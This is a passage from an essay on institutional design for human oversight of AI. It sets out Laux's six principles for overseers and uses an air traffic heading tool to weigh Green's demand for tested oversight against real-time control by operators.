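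Laux takes up Green's approach and adds an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Elections, courts and limited terms of office all assume that people in power may be incompetent or self-interested. Citizens can then trust the government with better reason. Laux wants to treat overseers of AI the same way, and proposes six principles:

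- Justification: institutions show that their overseers are competent, preferably through tests.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they don't depend on pleasing one client.
- Collective decisions: several people decide, so that one person's bad motives or errors count for less.
- Limited competence of institutions: no single oversight body acquires too much power, and others can check it.
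- Justiciability and accountability: people harmed by poor oversight can complain, appeal or sue.
- Transparency: institutions publish how oversight works and how well overseers perform.

Laux admits that the principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on every two years has less time to learn how a complicated system fails. Groups can amplify their members' errors as well as correct them. He also doubts that the two-person check on biometric matches makes the judgement much more accurate, because a group normally needs at least three members for that. The check may still guard against one person's bad motives.

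Laux wrote mainly about public bodies and before the AI Act was final. He thought the proposed Act could not easily be read as requiring empirical tests of overseers, but he wanted technical standards to require information on their performance. For the heading tool, a rotating team of examiners could run the planted-fault trial and publish detection rates for each type of fault. Publishing rates for named controllers would undermine just culture, so the figures should cover whole groups.

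He also sees a limit to testing. Counting deaths and injuries is uncontroversial, but people must agree on what a good outcome is before they can measure whether overseers protect fundamental rights. A hiring agency could publish a precise detection rate for "unfair" decisions, but that rate would depend entirely on the agency's own definition of fairness.

### When the committee isn't in the room

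Defenders of human oversight can fairly reply to Green that no institution can catch a failure as it happens. Even a review board with democratic procedures can't help when two aircraft are 90 seconds from losing the required distance. Laux similarly points out that people who audit or review decisions afterwards can't change the system's initial output. Later review can reverse some harms, as when the appeal court could vacate an order based on invented cases, but it can't undo a collision.

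The controller, in turn, can't do the institution's work. Nobody can work through 42 planted faults, compare three arrangements or discover that the tool fails mainly near storms during a shift. An institution that learns where the tool fails can forbid its use near storms, change the display or add staff, each of which makes the next 90 seconds easier for the controller. The two forms complement each other here, and Green's scheme leaves room for overseers who pass the test. Aviation already works partly this way, since equipment needs evidence before it enters service and controllers need a licence.

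When money is short, assigning an existing employee to watch a screen competes with running a long trial of whether the oversight works, because the assignment costs much less. A law that accepts the assignment as sufficient gives organisations little reason to pay for the trial. Green's criticism of oversight policies is strongest on this point.

A harder conflict arises when the trial shows that oversight is weak but the system is good. In the table of possible results, controllers who catch only 40% of the tool's faults fail a test that requires 80%. But with the tool, they produce 7 wrong headings per 10,000, compared with 50 for controllers working alone. A rule against using any system without proven oversight would leave controllers working alone, which is more dangerous.

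A regulator could approve the tool based on the combined result, provided the air traffic service finds other safeguards against the remaining faults and doesn't claim that its controllers will stop most of them. This is an option only if someone has measured how well the controllers do without the tool. In much of hiring and welfare, agencies have no such measurement, so they can't tell whether a poorly overseen system improves on the people it replaces. Green's demand for proof before use is easier to defend in those cases.
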